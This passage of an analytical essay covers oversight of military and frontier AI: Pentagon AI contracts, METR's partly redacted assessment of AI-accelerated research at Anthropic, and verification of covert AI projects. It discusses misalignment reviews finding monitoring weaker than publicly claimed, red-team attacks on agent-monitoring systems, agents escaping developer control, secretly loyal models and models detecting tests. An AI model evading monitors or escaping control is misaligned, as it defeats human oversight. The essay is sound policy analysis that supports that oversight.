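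Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, put some of these questions to Hegseth on 6 July (Warren, 2026). She asked for the full terms of all eight contracts and whether they were identical. She also asked whether the military used AI to select targets or analyse bulk data on Americans, and whether the contracts allowed surveillance that picked up Americans incidentally. OpenAI's ban on "deliberate" tracking does not make clear whether such incidental surveillance is allowed. Warren also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. She requested answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible, and no public reply is known.

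*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that its publisher, The Intercept, sued to obtain. A foreign army would learn little from a contract's limits on surveillance, and much more from the requests officers send to a model. A government that wanted to protect its operations could therefore release the terms and keep the requests secret.

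### Does weak oversight make the AI less useful?

Critics of these contracts mostly worry about civilians and privacy, but poor checks could also leave the military with tools that work badly. Toh and Ayoub write that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested, and that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" its department-wide efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. They also doubt whether the Pentagon always has the data it needs to monitor these systems, since the companies own them. American start-ups sent Ukraine autonomous drones that made frequent errors, were difficult to repair and failed against fairly simple jamming.

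This evidence only partly applies to language models on classified networks. The cuts concern the testing of major weapons, and the Pentagon did evaluate each version of Claude. Ukraine's soldiers discovered the drones' faults without an inspector's help because a crash is easy to notice. An error in an intelligence summary is harder to spot, and the reader may act on it without learning that it was wrong. Outside checks should therefore matter most for work such as intelligence summaries.

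The A-12 and the NSA's surveillance programme somewhat support that expectation, because in both cases reviewers who did not run the programme found serious mistakes once they saw the records. But checks can also hold a programme back, as the surveillance court's 2007 ruling did. Requiring officers to telephone a supplier during an operation could do similar harm. Keeping a log for reviewers with security clearance to read later would cause much less delay.

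The Pentagon's public evidence of success consists mostly of usage figures. When it announced the May agreements, it said that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil and had sent it tens of millions of requests. Warren objected that these figures measure use, not results. Michael has said that Maven's users like newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and find Grok faster than both. But users may well prefer a fast, fluent model without noticing that it makes more mistakes.

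The switch from Claude gave the Pentagon an opportunity to compare the accuracy of AI suppliers. It could give Claude's replacements a sample of old intelligence questions whose answers it now knows, and compare the results with Claude's earlier answers. Warren asked what testing of this kind the Pentagon does. The Pentagon could publish overall error rates without revealing any of the questions.

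A further test would measure what outside reviewers add. Suppose cleared reviewers with no stake in the programme re-examined 1,000 summaries that analysts had written with a model's help, and found serious errors in 60. If the analysts had caught 58 of those, outside review would have improved the work very little. If they had caught only 20, the military would have been relying on 40 faulty summaries without knowing it. Repeating the exercise in units with and without regular outside review would show whether the reviews reduced how many errors analysts missed, and how much time the reviews took.

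## Building advanced AI in secret: companies, a state project and a hidden project

A developer that puts a model on a classified network can see little of what the military does with it. Outsiders know similarly little about the models that developers keep to themselves. Companies such as Anthropic say openly that they are building more capable AI, but they use new models internally before release and keep their methods confidential. A government could go further and classify the whole effort, as some Americans have proposed. If countries agreed to halt such work, a government might secretly continue it.

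### Models that only employees use

Anthropic had its Mythos class of models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In between, a limited group of partners used them to strengthen their defences against hackers. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that Anthropic had waited for stronger safeguards against misuse, and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. The newsletter writer thezvi reprints his explanation in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

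The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three other Anthropic models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had not released them by early November, but its staff could already use such models to write code and run experiments for the next generation.

A company loses little effectiveness by keeping a model internal. Its own engineers can use the model all day, find its faults and score it on standard tests. The company gives up sales, and it does not learn how millions of outside users would break the model. People trying to judge how fast AI is advancing lose more. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The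 internal models' scores contradict that argument.

### What METR saw and what its readers could not

Those scores became public because Anthropic gave access to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models and their risks. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research.

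METR saw test scores for unreleased models, years of data on training methods and computing power, internal surveys, and counts of the code written across the company and in some research teams. It also interviewed about 15 members of staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask for, or get, a chance to try the unreleased models.

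Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate from an index that combines many tests was 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI's help with the research, but called that figure very uncertain.

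METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

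Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he thought publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it, and so worsen the risk METR was worried about.

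Outsiders can therefore read METR's verdict and part of the benchmark analysis, but not most of the reasons. The missing reasons matter most for forecasts. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that statement, and METR said its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more detail. Another team might have interpreted the same data differently, but outsiders have no way to check.

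### Which redactions protected a method

McCandlish's argument is strong where the evidence for a claim would also show others how to reproduce the work. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had attributed a sudden jump in the ability of its model Mythos Preview to human researchers rather than AI. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that its most direct evidence, interviews with those researchers, was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. Outsiders given enough detail to check the claim would also have learned how to reproduce the advance.

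The argument is much weaker for a single number. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's best guess was slightly under two. Anthropic thought this guess was probably too high but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A rival could not have copied anything from the private version's less certain wording. It might have taken the number as a reason to automate its own research sooner, but rivals were already doing that.

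The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by then. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, judging by what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress.

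A similar gap appeared in a review of another chapter of the August report, on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

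In both chapters, the private text was less reassuring than the public one. But both chapters come from one company's report, and the company had chosen to show the private text to a critic. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which relied on a good deal of non-public evidence, and also objected to its reasoning. A staff survey that the company cited had too small a sample and questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk.

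Redactions also depend on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. It records that, apart from exceptions it names, the four companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. A competitor would probably gain less from learning how an agent misbehaves than from learning how to train one faster.

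### Better access, with the company still choosing the reviewer

In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged papers or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators start with less access and need permission to publish.

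Such access can help the company as well as the public. METR lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking a developer's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October. Both times they found several weaknesses that were new to the company. The planners of the Iran hostage rescue had rejected such critics to protect secrecy, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have lost anything by admitting them.

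The company still decides who reviews it. A second team, for example at a government institute whose staff have clearances, could read the redacted pages without any rival seeing them and say whether it agreed with METR. A published statement of agreement would reveal no method and would tell outsiders much more than another assurance from METR. thezvi goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

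### The case for a classified state project

The most common argument for moving AI development into a state project is that companies may fail to protect their models. Developers spend enormous sums on training a model, but anyone who copies the resulting file of numbers, called weights, can run the model without repeating the training. By contrast, Soviet engineers who received the design of the plutonium bomb still had to produce the plutonium.

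*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security for model weights. Each level should usually defeat a stronger class of attacker than the one before.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough budget of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs working for a few days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A capable professional working for some weeks | Up to $10,000 |
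| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

RAND's researchers thought that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach the fifth level. That level calls for isolated networks, closely inspected hardware and very few people with access to the weights.

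In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected Chinese spies to steal whatever the companies failed to guard. He predicted that by about 2028 the US government would run advanced AI development itself, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as generally capable as people.

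A state project could also end some of the secrecy between developers. Anthropic cut material from METR's report so that other developers would not catch up. If researchers from these companies worked on one project, they could share what they now hide from one another and stop repeating the same failed experiments. This advantage would come from merging the teams rather than from classifying their work.

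### What a state project would lose

Classification would shrink the pool of researchers, because the United States normally gives clearances only to its citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied the top fifth of AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 and found that 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some of the first group have since become citizens, and a government can make exceptions, as the Manhattan Project did for refugees. But vetting takes time and can miss spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a refugee physicist who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

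Secrecy would also slow the exchange of ideas and tools. Isolated networks keep researchers from using outside tools, and a strict need-to-know rule would keep them from sharing work with colleagues. A project could avoid that rule by letting people talk freely inside a guarded site, as Los Alamos did. Isolated networks are harder to avoid if the aim is to stop the best-funded spies in the world.

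Any estimate of how much the fifth level would slow research is a guess, because no company was working at that level when RAND described it. The slowdown has to be weighed against the risk of theft. Suppose a project is 12 months ahead of a foreign rival, and strict security cuts its pace by a fifth. Two years of work would then take two and a half, and the project would lose half its lead. Without the security, a theft of the weights might erase the whole lead. By this measure, the security is worth having only if the chance of such a theft would otherwise be more than 50 per cent. If security cut the pace by only a tenth, the work would take about 2.7 months longer, and a 22 per cent chance of theft would be enough to justify it.

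A thief who steals a model does not get the team that will build the next one, so the example overstates the damage to the lead by assuming that theft ends it. However, the thief could also misuse a dangerous model, and a calculation about leads leaves out that harm.

Guarding the weights does not require hiding the project from lawyers, legislators or outside evaluators, but the people running a classified project would be tempted to hide it from them anyway. METR's criticisms reached the public because Anthropic had agreed to publication. In a state project, an evaluator who published the same criticisms might go to prison, and an official who preferred a more optimistic assessment could withhold the critical one, as managers of the A-12 aircraft in effect did with its cost reports.

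A national project is also unlikely to surprise a rival. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would notice one of this size and might sabotage it before it succeeded. The government could classify the work but could not hide the data centre. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, at 700 watts each and perhaps as much again for servers and cooling, would draw about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use.

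### Safeguards for a centralised project

Some researchers accept that a state project may happen and ask how to prevent its abuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that a few leaders with sole control of very capable AI could use it to seize power, since they would need the cooperation of fewer soldiers and officials. They propose written rules on legitimate use, AI systems that refuse to break those rules whoever gives the order, and audits to check that nobody has trained a model to be secretly loyal to one person. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the best systems, so that overseers don't have weaker tools than the people they oversee.

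Ideas for checking companies would also suit a state project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests placing full-time auditors inside important AI organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also proposes that employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is going on, so that a lie would need several people instead of one. He designed both measures to enforce a ban on certain research, but a resident auditor could check a project's safety claims equally well.

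These safeguards would do little harm to secrecy if the auditors had clearances and worked on site, as the FBI's staff did at the NSA. They would slow the work somewhat, and they depend on the government wanting them. The rule that AI should refuse unlawful orders may be the hardest to get adopted, because the Pentagon has treated the refusals a supplier trained into its AI as a security risk.

### A hidden project under an agreement

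Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an international agreement to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. It would control chips and forbid some research. A government that signed it and secretly kept developing such AI would be less efficient because it had to hide the work, as the Soviet biological weapons programme was.

A government running a hidden project would have trouble getting chips. Only a handful of companies, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel, make the advanced ones, so inspectors can track chips from the factory. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider this more reliable than searching the world for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites, install cameras and check for missing chips. This could begin at once if governments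 let the inspectors in. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive but first need better protection against tampering.

Staff would also be scarce. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, though the number could range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. Once the work became a crime, many of them would refuse to do it and investors would leave. He guesses that total effort on such research would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The people who remained could not publish, attend conferences or ask a supplier's engineers for help.

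Inspectors would look for traces of these needs. Scher lists 28 measures, among them financial intelligence on chip rentals and hiring, interviews with known researchers, searches of premises and files, and tests for models that have improved without explanation. Researchers leave a paper trail because they need to record their experiments. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. Scher would copy this right, although no member has ever used it.

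Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways of finding a covert project. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For secret AI work, Scher adds that an informant's family could also be offered asylum.

Whistleblowers are much more likely to expose a large project than a small one. Suppose each employee has one chance in a thousand of reporting the project in any year, independently of the others. With 500 employees, the chance that somebody reports it within three years is 78 per cent; with 50, it is 14 per cent. The Soviet biological programme suggests that even a large staff may keep quiet under a watchful police state, but its scientists had no reward for reporting it and no inspectors to approach.

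Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification methods they had examined needed years of research before they could be used, though physical access could often replace missing technology. A government that agreed to inspections would also have to trust that inspectors were not stealing its secrets.

### How far behind would it be?

A shortage of chips can be turned into a delay. Compute is the amount of computation that goes into training or running a model. Suppose a hidden project has a fraction f of the leaders' compute, and the leaders' compute grows g-fold a year. The project has today what the leaders had L years ago, so f multiplied by g to the power L equals 1. Solving this gives

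L = ln(1/f) / ln(g).

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. METR is confident that Anthropic's recent speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, which is a reason not to raise the fivefold estimate. At fivefold growth, a project with a hundredth of the leaders' compute is about 2.9 years behind them, and at fourfold growth it is about 3.3 years behind.

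| Share of the leaders' compute | Lag if leaders grow 3-fold a year | 4-fold | 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 1/100 | 4.2 years | 3.3 years | 2.9 years |
| 1/1,000 | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 4.3 years |

Faster growth makes the lag shorter because the leaders were at the project's level more recently. The formula also assumes the project grows as fast as the leaders do. If inspectors froze the project's chip supply while the leaders kept growing, it would fall another year behind every year.

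A lag of about three years is less reassuring than it seems, because it is measured against leaders who keep advancing. If an agreement stopped them, the hidden project would only need to reach the forbidden capability, and it could take as long as it liked provided that nobody found it.

In that case, the project's timeline depends on how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute required. Suppose the forbidden capability needs 100 times the project's compute at today's efficiency, and the project cannot get more chips. If better algorithms cut the compute requirement to a third each year, the project reaches the capability in ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years. A threefold yearly gain is close to Epoch AI's estimate for language models over the decade to 2023, when a whole industry was working on them. If the ban slowed the gain to 1.5-fold, the project would need about 11 years. If AI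 systems did the research and raised the gain to tenfold, it would need two years.

Limits on chips therefore gain time, but how much depends on research that those limits alone do not stop, so Scher and his colleagues want controls on both chips and research. Research is also much harder to detect. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

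However, many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, and the benefit of several of the most important advances depends on scale. A project with few chips could have plenty of ideas but be unable to tell which were good, so the tenfold case is probably too pessimistic about what an agreement could achieve. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of compute holds research back. The redacted part of METR's report dealt with that question, so governments considering an agreement have a reason to ask to read it.

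### What AI changes about the cost of secrecy

The biggest problem in the older secret programmes was usually that staff could not talk to one another or to anyone outside. AI may reduce this problem. A copy of a model needs no clearance, does not change employers and can read every compartment's files if its operators allow it. A team of 50 with thousands of copies might do work that once took an institute, and far fewer people would be able to leak it. As of October 2026 this was still mostly a prospect, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research more by assisting people than by working alone.

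A project that replaces researchers with copies of an AI model gives inspectors fewer people to interview, but it needs chips to run those copies, which gives inspectors more hardware to look for. For a hidden project, this is a bad trade as long as inspectors can track chips well, but it improves as models need less computing power to run. An acknowledged state project would gain more, because it does not need to hide its power lines and its worst shortage would be of researchers with security clearances.

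AI is also easier to test in private than most weapons. The A-12's managers had no aircraft to fly, but a closed team can score a new model on thousands of problems in an afternoon and learn whether a method worked. A secret project could therefore make good progress on coding or mathematics without much outside criticism. It is much harder to test whether a model will behave well when it has real power, or whether it can tell that it is being tested. Jurkovic and colleagues doubted that their methods would detect a higher risk than the one Anthropic had reported, even though they could read the internal report. A project that allowed no such outside review would be most likely to go wrong in these areas, and high test scores would not warn its managers.
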